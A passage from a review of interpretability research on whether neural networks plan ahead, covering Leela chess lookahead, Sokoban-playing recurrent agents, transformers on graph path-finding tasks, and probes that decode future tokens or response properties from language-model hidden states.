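To find out whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz looked for three-move puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and then gave at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up in each line. The squares also had to differ enough to distinguish the two lines, and the solution couldn't end in checkmate. These conditions left 609 of about 4 million puzzles, and the sets for which he plots results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

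Labeling the lines A and B, he found that patching the target square of B's first move raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because the policy head reads B's score from that square. More interestingly, patching the target square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too.

Information about the later part of both lines can therefore affect the same decision. This goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues showed, but the network may be comparing the lines less than it seems. The policy head turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Suppose both first moves start at 50%. If the patch lowers B's score by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, A rises to 73%.

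Leela could therefore be scoring each first move separately, using information about what follows it, and comparing the moves only in the final softmax. L12H12 fits this account, since it seems to carry information within each line but not between lines. MCTS also evaluates its candidates separately and then picks one, so Leela would still be doing a simple form of search if each score reflected an evaluation of where the line leads. But the experiment didn't locate such an evaluation, and patching a square may only have disrupted the representation of the move itself.

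The evidence that Leela compares alternative futures is suggestive at best, because the samples are small and the two moves have unequal probabilities in half or more of the puzzles.

### Right answers that the last layers override

All these experiments except the one on alternative lines used puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek studied what happens in some puzzles that it fails.

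They adapted the logit lens, a technique that applies a network's output head to its earlier layers to see what the network would answer if it stopped there. For each layer, they switched off the contribution of every later layer and let the policy head choose a move. The resulting policies play badly through most of the network and then improve quickly, from a rating of 1117 at layer 11 to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at layer 14, the last (layers are numbered from 0). This improvement begins at about the depth where information about the third move reaches the first move's square.

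One puzzle that Leela solves closely resembles the worked example with the colours reversed. Black gives check with a knight on g3, White's pawn takes it, and a rook move to h6 is mate. The knight move is the top move at layer 6, with 27%. At layers 9 and 10, a queen check that loses the queen leads with almost 50%. At layer 12, the rook move to h6 leads with 52%. The knight move returns to the top at layer 13 and ends with nearly 88%.

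Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move at layer 12 as a positional idea, but it is also the third move of the solution, played two plies too early. If the network stores a future move on that move's own squares, a policy head applied too soon could output it as the move to play now. This explanation fits the patching results, but one puzzle can't establish it.

In other puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They used almost the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so that the network could play the rest of the winning line after the first move.

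A network whose top move changes from layer to layer will sometimes pick the right one by luck, so the researchers repeated the earlier lookahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle layers. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, it had more influence than a random square normally would. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

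They then tested whether the right answer depended on this information, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the third move's square was influential and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. After they removed the special weight in L12H12, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all of that head's other weights. Removing both the special weight and the corresponding weight in a head that partly backs up L12H12 raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, since other routes may carry the same information. The results show that lookahead produced many of the right answers, but not how the network reached the rest.

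### What overrides the answer

The solutions to about 87% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles Leela plays a quiet move instead of the right one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

They measured each layer's preferences using the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine. For each term, such as king safety, they calculated how much every legal move would change it, then averaged these changes, weighting them by the layer's move probabilities. Early and middle layers gave more probability to moves that create threats. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

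To test whether this preference causes the failures, the researchers calculated which change to the hidden states at layer 13 would put less weight on the opponent's threats, and shifted the state of every square in that direction. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the strength of the shift on a different set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

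Steering may work just by making the network more aggressive, since the solution to 98.3% of forgotten puzzles begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers checked whether the evaluation terms that best identify such moves were also the best for steering. They found a moderate correlation, but steering with the threat terms worked better than that correlation could explain.

Even so, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than uncover answers that the network had already reached and then overridden. Success on puzzles also doesn't imply better chess, as the Chessformer retrained on puzzles showed.

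Leela's policy head learned to match the results of search, so the search itself might have favoured the safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generated Leela's training games on each forgotten puzzle. The right move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles, and 93.1% of visits on average. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have had a clear signal to play the solution. Its mistakes therefore come from a failure to generalise rather than from the training target.

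The full engine usually recovers when it searches. By construction, the network's top move is wrong in every forgotten puzzle, but the engine finds the right move in 53.7% of them with a budget of 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. In these positions, search helps partly by reversing a choice that the last layers got wrong after earlier layers had got it right. A network's strength without search can therefore understate how much it has worked out.

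### What the value head represents

All the interventions above measured a change in the policy head's output. Jenner and colleagues used the value head only to help choose corrupted boards. Their results are still relevant to the value head because the two heads share the same 15 layers, which contain everything they found. The value head compresses the hidden state of each square to 32 numbers, joins the results into one list of 2,048, and computes the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss from that list. In the worked puzzle, its input includes the state of h4. None of the three studies patched that square and measured the effect on the predicted result, so it is unknown whether the value head uses information about the third move.

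Earlier work on AlphaZero looked for concepts instead of moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on the network's hidden states to predict the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety and threats. AlphaZero's policy and value heads also share their layers, so a concept that a probe can read there is available to both. These terms describe the current board. Some involve possible moves, such as whether a pawn could safely advance to attack a stronger piece, but Stockfish computes them from a formula without generating a line of play. A value head could build a decent estimate from such concepts without any lookahead.

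The most direct evidence about Leela's value head comes from the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy head chose. This comparison includes one ply of explicit lookahead, because someone has to play each move on the board and run the network again, so it doesn't show that the value head can identify the right move from the original position alone.

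At the puzzle position itself, the value head misses the win too. Sandmann and colleagues report these average predictions for the player who has to find the move:

| Puzzles | Chance of winning at the puzzle position | Chance of winning after the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

If the values were exact, the two columns would be equal by the minimax rule. The difference between them is what one ply of explicit search adds to the value head's estimate. It is 54 percentage points for forgotten puzzles and still about 26 for solved ones.

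In one forgotten puzzle, the solution is a rook sacrifice on g4. The policy head gives this move a probability of 88% when applied at layer 10, but only 12% in the final output. The value head gives the player a 4.5% chance of winning from the puzzle position and a 97.9% chance after the rook captures on g4.

The value head may have learned to approximate an average over Leela's possible next moves. Sandmann and colleagues took its estimate after each legal move and averaged these estimates, weighting each by the probability Leela gave that move. For forgotten puzzles, the average was a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the right move, which had an average probability of 16.9%. For solved puzzles, the two figures were further apart, with a weighted average of 70.4% and a direct estimate of 63.0%.

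So the value head's estimate is roughly the average result Leela would get if it drew its next move from its own policy head. Leela's two heads tend to succeed and fail together, whereas the tic-tac-toe network chose a winning move while predicting a loss. Leela's heads may do this because both rely on the same information in the shared layers, or because the puzzles it solves look more promising on the surface. Only an intervention that measures the value output could decide between these explanations.

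The value head was trained on a harder target than this, the results of games in which both sides searched. In forgotten puzzles, the search puts 93.1% of its visits on the right move. If the player wins 75.6% of the time after that move, a value head that hit its target would give these positions a winning chance of about 70%. The actual value head gives 21.6%, so its single pass misses most of what the search would have found in these positions.

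## Small networks trained on planning tasks

Researchers can explain how lookahead works more fully in small puzzle-solving networks than in Leela. They can generate as many puzzles as they need, compute the right answer to each one, and control how often each kind of difficulty appears in training. Two of the best-studied networks have about 1.2 million and 1.3 million parameters, few enough for a small team to inspect every part.

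### A Sokoban player with no search module

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 10×10 Sokoban levels with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions work, without an explicit model of the game to search with. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a hidden state for every square. In the main version, three layers update this state, and the network makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move.

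The DRC is recurrent, so it repeatedly updates its state using the same weights. It also carries that state from one move to the next, whereas a network like Leela's starts afresh with every position.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent that simulated future steps with a learned model of the game solved 84%.

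Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. They tested the last property by making the trained DRC stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. The DRC therefore passes Garfinkel's test that more time should improve the decision, although no outside procedure generates future positions for it.

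These results support the claim that the network's output reflects future consequences. They also suggest a planning process inside the network, but extra steps might help for another reason, so researchers had to look at the hidden states.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a DRC of the same design. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels were up, down, left, right and never, and came from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

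Each probe had 160 parameters and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes can therefore read specific future steps from the hidden state.

Drawing the arrows after each tick showed that the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the first route ran into an obstacle and the arrows switched to a longer route or a different target. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

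In a larger test, the agent stood still for the first five steps, or 15 ticks, of each of 1,000 levels. The arrows matched its later behaviour better as the ticks passed. The plan could have been improving or only becoming more stable, but the network also solves more levels after extra computation, which suggests the plan was improving.

The researchers then altered the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the move that leads along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

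| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows on other squares changed too, as they would if the network had formed a new plan around the altered squares. This is strong evidence that the states affect what the network does.

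*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests on difficult levels instead of simple, hand-made ones. A probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the probe's reading at a box's square sent the box in the chosen direction 49% of the time. Some attempts failed because the chosen push would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

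The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It does this mostly at the start of a level, and its plan at those moments predicts its later moves less accurately than usual. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The network seems to have learned during training to gain time for computation before making a push it can't undo.

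### How the network extends and discards routes

Neither set of probes showed how the network turns one version of the plan into the next. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them represent routes. A high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

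The network builds a route as follows:

1. Filters that read the board activate route channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend these short segments square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the extension. The same filters carry the negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
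4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

When the researchers erased what the route channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. They found the same kinds of filter in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

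They also built a level in which a box had two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. After they removed the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

Later work found that the DRC represents two routes at once and has a mechanism that chooses between them. This is the closest any of these game-playing networks comes to the fourth claim, that a network compares alternative futures. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no sign of two plans at once or of a value attached to a plan.

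The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects first, and the choice doesn't depend on a prediction of each route's reward. The game penalizes every step, but the strength of a route's activations doesn't reflect its length. If routes grow by one square per tick from each end, a route of 6 squares connects after 3 ticks and one of 10 squares after 5, by which time the shorter route may have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They compare the activations to a value function, which is fair in that information about whether a route is good or bad spreads along it. But the alternatives are routes for a single box, and the network doesn't seem to score whole solutions against each other as MCTS scores moves.

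### Why recurrence helps

The DRC's three layers and three ticks give it nine layers of sequential computation per move. Extending a route one square at a time would use these up quickly, but the hidden state persists, so the network can continue the same route on its next move. After ten moves, it has done 90 layers of computation on the level. The same filters run at every tick and on every square, so the network needs to learn only one copy of the rule for extending a route. A network without recurrence has to learn a separate copy in each layer that uses the rule, and has to finish in one pass.

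Recurrence isn't essential for representing a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that affects behaviour in a non-recurrent network, although their other main results didn't carry over to it. Recurrence also doesn't let a network extend its plans indefinitely. When they adapted the DRC, a recurrent network, to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors, it solved every grid up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how much computation time it had. Strengthening the filters that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 later let the network solve a 40×40 level, which suggests that long routes had been fading before they were complete.

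### A transformer that works back from the goal

A transformer has to do any lookahead for its next token within a fixed number of layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out how a six-layer transformer does this when it finds paths in trees. Each prompt listed the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The model then wrote the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

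At a branching node, the model has to pick the child that leads to the goal. Searching forward could require exploring every branch, but each node has only one parent, so searching backward from the goal involves no choices. The model's first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node and copies the goal to the position where the next node will appear. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the parent of the last node reached and adds it to that position.

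If the path is 3, 8, 2, 7, the model starts from 7 and collects 2 and then 8. Since 8 is a child of the root, the model writes 8. Its hidden state already contains 2 and 7, which it will write later.

To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree in which the head should have reached the same node. If the account is correct, the swap should make no difference. The model kept nearly all of its performance for goals up to five edges away, which is the farthest that the layers after the first can climb.

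For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes and then joins the pieces. It stores these pieces at positions in the prompt that hold nothing useful, such as commas. Corrupting them had almost no effect on paths of up to five edges but a clear effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the model favours children that aren't dead ends, which is often enough to guess right on a long path.

A transformer trained only to predict the next token can represent later tokens and use them to choose the current one. Only one path leads back from the goal, so the transformer's main method doesn't compare alternative futures.

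### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found that the same kind of training fails on a task that looks easier. Several arms lead out from a start node, none of them branches, and the goal lies at the end of one arm. The model reads a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

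- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. During training, the model receives the correct path so far and predicts the next node.

| Path so far | Correct next node | Simplest general method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Work back from 7 through 2 to 8 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the connection that starts at 2 |

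Only the first prediction requires lookahead. A model can get the other two right with a simple lookup that ignores the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. A model that has learned only the lookup has to guess between 8, 5 and 9 and then follows that arm to its end, so it finds the right path a third of the time.

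In experiments on graphs with *d* arms, accuracy on new graphs was about 1/*d*, both for transformers and for Mamba, a different architecture. The failure also occurred in GPT-2 Large, which had already trained on ordinary text. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed its arm, whether or not it led to the goal.

The first node is hard to learn because the model has to get every lookup in a chain right before its prediction improves. If there were 10 candidate operations for each of 4 lookups, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work, and getting three lookups right would be no better than guessing. Learning to predict the later nodes on the path could have taught the model the intermediate steps, but it has already found an easier way to predict those nodes.

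Two changes to training support this explanation. When the model had to write the path in reverse (7, 2, 8, 4), every step became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. Training the model to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct nodes usually failed, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first. A transformer can therefore carry out the solution, but ordinary next-token training doesn't teach it to do so.

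Frydenlund found that the shortcut is only part of the problem. He trained a model to predict only the first node, so there was no shortcut to learn, and it still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who also ran this experiment, think the shortcut blocks learning indirectly, by using up training signal that the model needs to find the solution.

Frydenlund then changed how the prompt presents the graph. He counted how many of 11 training runs reached at least 95% accuracy:

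| Connections | Position of the goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each arm in order | After the graph | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Each arm in order | Before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So next-token training can succeed on this task if the prompt makes each arm easy to recognise. But shuffling the connections doesn't always prevent learning, because the tree-climbing transformer also learned from shuffled lists. It probably succeeded partly because paths in trees include choices at many distances from the goal, so a model can learn to climb one edge when the goal is near, then two, then more. The star graph doesn't allow this gradual learning because its only choice is a full arm's length from the goal.

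### Learned search on larger graphs

Experiments with other graphs support this explanation. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step towards a goal in graphs with up to 41 nodes. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them had low accuracy when the task required five. They then built a balanced training set in which every distance up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A model trained on this set was nearly perfect on all their test graphs, including star graphs.

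Besides the distances in its training set, this experiment differed from the star-graph experiments in two ways. The model predicted only the next node, and each position in the prompt could use information from any other position, not just earlier ones as in an ordinary language model. The result still shows that a transformer can learn this kind of search from single-step examples.

The model's method is faster than climbing one edge per layer. For every node, it stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for node 1 contains node 3, and the set for node 3 contains node 5, the model can add 5 to the set for 1. Each merge can double the distance covered, from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8. A correct next step is any neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. The sets therefore cover alternatives as well as the right path, but the only evaluation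 they provide is whether the goal can be reached.

But the models only worked over a limited range of distances. One trained on distances up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting them write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't produce robust search.

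A later result may explain part of this. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs where the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3^L steps. Training on graphs within this limit moves the model towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it moves the model towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit. Training on examples that exceed what a model's layers can compute can therefore make it worse at search.

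*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that the type of graph also matters for models that learn a graph's connections from separate training examples instead of reading them in the prompt. A model can avoid the need for depth by writing down the backward path, so that the lookahead happens in the text instead of the hidden state. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that training can teach a shallow transformer to write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

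### From toy tasks to language models

In these experiments, implicit lookahead developed when a network could repeat a simple operation enough times to cover the distance, and when training rewarded it for covering short distances before long ones. The star graph task does not meet the second condition. Ordinary text may meet it better, because later words constrain earlier ones at many distances, from the noun after "a" or "an" to the rhyme at the end of a line. None of these studies tested whether the short cases help a language model learn the long ones.

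Bachmann and Nagarajan are more pessimistic. They imagine a model trained on novels that present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that uses the backstory. The novelist had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but the model can learn to predict the resolution from the text before it, much as it looks up the next node in an arm. They conjecture that the model would then write arbitrary conflicts and force contrived endings onto them, though they note that this would be hard to test.

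The toy tasks also remove much of what makes language difficult. Each node is a single token, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the goal is stated outright. A language model usually has to infer what a text is leading up to, and many endings may be acceptable. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that large language models may not use similar mechanisms even for the same path-finding task. The DRC's design suits its game particularly well because it has a piece of hidden state for every square of the board.

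The failures on large graphs are also hard to extrapolate to large language models. They occurred in small transformers trained from scratch on one task, while large language models have many more layers and far more varied training. But the small networks do suggest specific mechanisms to look for, such as a representation of a later token at the position where the model chooses the current one.

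## Future text read from a language model's hidden states

In the planning tasks, researchers knew the right answer in advance and could look for it inside the network. Ordinary text has many acceptable continuations, so researchers can instead let a language model write its own and then test how much of it they can read from the hidden states that preceded it.

### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one from the hidden state at a single position and layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and they would try to predict "York" from the hidden state at "in".

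The simplest decoders were linear maps from the hidden state to the later token. Others copied the state into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue from there. The most successful version replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to make the model produce the later text.

The decoders differed widely in how often they matched GPT-J's own choice of the second token ahead:

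| Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of token pairs | 20.1% |
| Transplant into an ordinary prompt | about 20% |
| Linear map | about 25% |
| Transplant into a trained prompt | over 48% |

The best decoder was right 26% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read in the last layer. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably more predictable than average.

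### Three explanations for a successful probe

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three reasons why a decoder might find future information in a hidden state. The state may contain a stored relation, such as a learned association between Madison Square Garden and New York. The model may have already computed the later words for that particular text. Or the state may contain only clues from which the decoder has learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one reason can apply at once.

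The third explanation is a real possibility for GPT-J, because the best decoder contains a complete copy of GPT-J. In Pal and colleagues' procedure, this copy also receives the tokens in between, so its input already includes "New" when it predicts "York". The trained prompt may help the copy use information in the transplanted state, or just help it predict what usually follows "New". Training the same prompt without a transplanted state would show how much of the 48% comes from predicting the usual next word.

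The linear maps don't have this advantage, but they beat the token-pair frequencies by only about five percentage points.

### Preparation or by-product?

Even if the information is in the state, the model may not have put it there for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help it predict the next token but will help at a later position. With "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later positions need, so the model helps later predictions without specially preparing for them.

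Ordinary training can produce either. The total loss is the sum of the losses at all positions:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The computation at position *i* affects the loss ℓᵢ directly, and it also affects later losses because later positions can attend to the hidden states at *i*. Training therefore rewards the model for making those states useful to later positions, even if this makes the prediction at *i* somewhat worse.

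Wu and colleagues removed this reward with "myopic" training, in which later positions can still read earlier states, but their errors no longer change how the model computes those states. Any resulting increase in overall loss, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching had helped.

They first tried this on a task designed to reward preparation. At each step, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability *p* it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number isn't needed for the current output. But computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives.

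| Probability *p* of the sum | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

(The losses are divided by *p*. Always answering zero gives 1.26.)

Linear probes found the sine of each number in the ordinary model's first layer. The probes can't have computed it themselves, since x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. When *p* is 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten steps requires the sum is 0.99¹⁰, so the model never needs about 90% of the sines it computes.

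This is clear evidence of pre-caching, but the cached value is the sine of a number the model has already received. A model can therefore prepare for later positions without representing any future token.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Myopic training raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 3.8% to 3.3%. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading them, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from breadcrumbs.

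They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the next one. A model that used the ordinary model's earlier states but only had to predict the next token reached a loss of 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from the 70-million model upwards. The models had already been trained in the ordinary way before myopic training began, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. On the other hand, 64 tokens leave little room for preparation to help. The largest current models are far bigger, and how much they pre-cache is unknown.

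### A summary of every possible future

The correct probability of the next token depends on all the endings that could follow. But a good predictor needs to track more than that probability, because two histories can have the same next-token probabilities and still lead to different text later.

In a sequence built from groups of three bits, the first two bits of each group are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the first bit is 0, the next two must be 00 or 11, and if it is 1, they must be 01 or 10. The second bit is 0 half the time in both cases, but a model needs the first bit to predict the third. The groups have no markers between them, so the model also has to work out where each one begins.

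The optimal way to keep track is a belief state, the probability of each hidden condition that the source of the sequence could be in, given the symbols so far. After each new symbol x, Bayes' rule updates it:

new b(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) P(x, s′ | s), summed over all conditions s

Here b(s) is the probability of condition s before the update, and P(x, s′ | s) is the probability that a source in condition s produces x and moves to s′. The belief state determines the probability of every possible future sequence, so an ideal predictor can discard everything else about the past.

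*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) tests whether transformers learn such a summary. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from sources whose rules they knew, and calculated the ideal belief state for each history. One source had three hidden conditions, so each belief state is a set of three probabilities and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal, and a linear map from the transformer's hidden states reproduced it.

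The three-bit source was a harder test, because several of its belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues had to combine hidden states from several layers to recover these belief states. So next-token training had led the model to represent information about later symbols that it didn't need for predicting the next one.

This result makes it much less surprising that future text can be decoded from hidden states. A hidden state that summarises the past well should let an observer predict later tokens as far as the past determines them, even if the model never generated a possible future internally.

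The experiment depends on knowing the source's rules. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief state for English, so researchers working with ordinary language models have to choose which features of the future text to look for.

### Properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes with one hidden layer to predict properties of the entire response from the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

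| Task given to the model | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Follow an ordinary instruction | Length of the response |
| Solve a maths problem in steps | Number of steps |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which animal, out of four |
| Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which option, out of five |
| Analyse a hard question, then answer it | Whether the answer will be correct |
| Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | Whether the model's view will match the facts |

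The probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values for the tuned models and more weakly for the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task, it was less accurate but still beat the baseline. Within each model family, probes worked better on larger models.

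Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because much about the response can often be predicted from the prompt alone. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" is likely to get a longer answer than a request for a date. A maths problem with many quantities usually takes more steps, and a story set on a farm is likely to include certain animals. A probe could use these features of the prompt even if the hidden states contained no plan for the response, so a predictor given only the prompt's text would be a fairer baseline.

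The tuned models were poor at estimating the length of their own responses when asked, and the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length. The probes did much better. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about their plans than they can report. But the gap may also arise because models are bad at converting a rough representation of length into a number of tokens, which they rarely need to count.

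They also used probes to predict two properties, the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer, while the model was writing. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle, and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. However, the probes were trained on states from the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information differently once it starts writing.

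### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the whole next paragraph, rather than properties chosen in advance, from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They used two decoders on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

The first method needs no training. It copies the hidden states from every layer into a new run of the same model, whose only input is a paragraph break, and the model generates text from there. The second method trains a linear map on the model's own outputs to predict, from the hidden states, a vector that summarises the next paragraph. A separate program then turns the vector back into text.

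To put the results in context, the researchers also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph and let it guess the rest. They scored each output by its similarity in meaning to the original paragraph:

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 |
| States copied into a blank context | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
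| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

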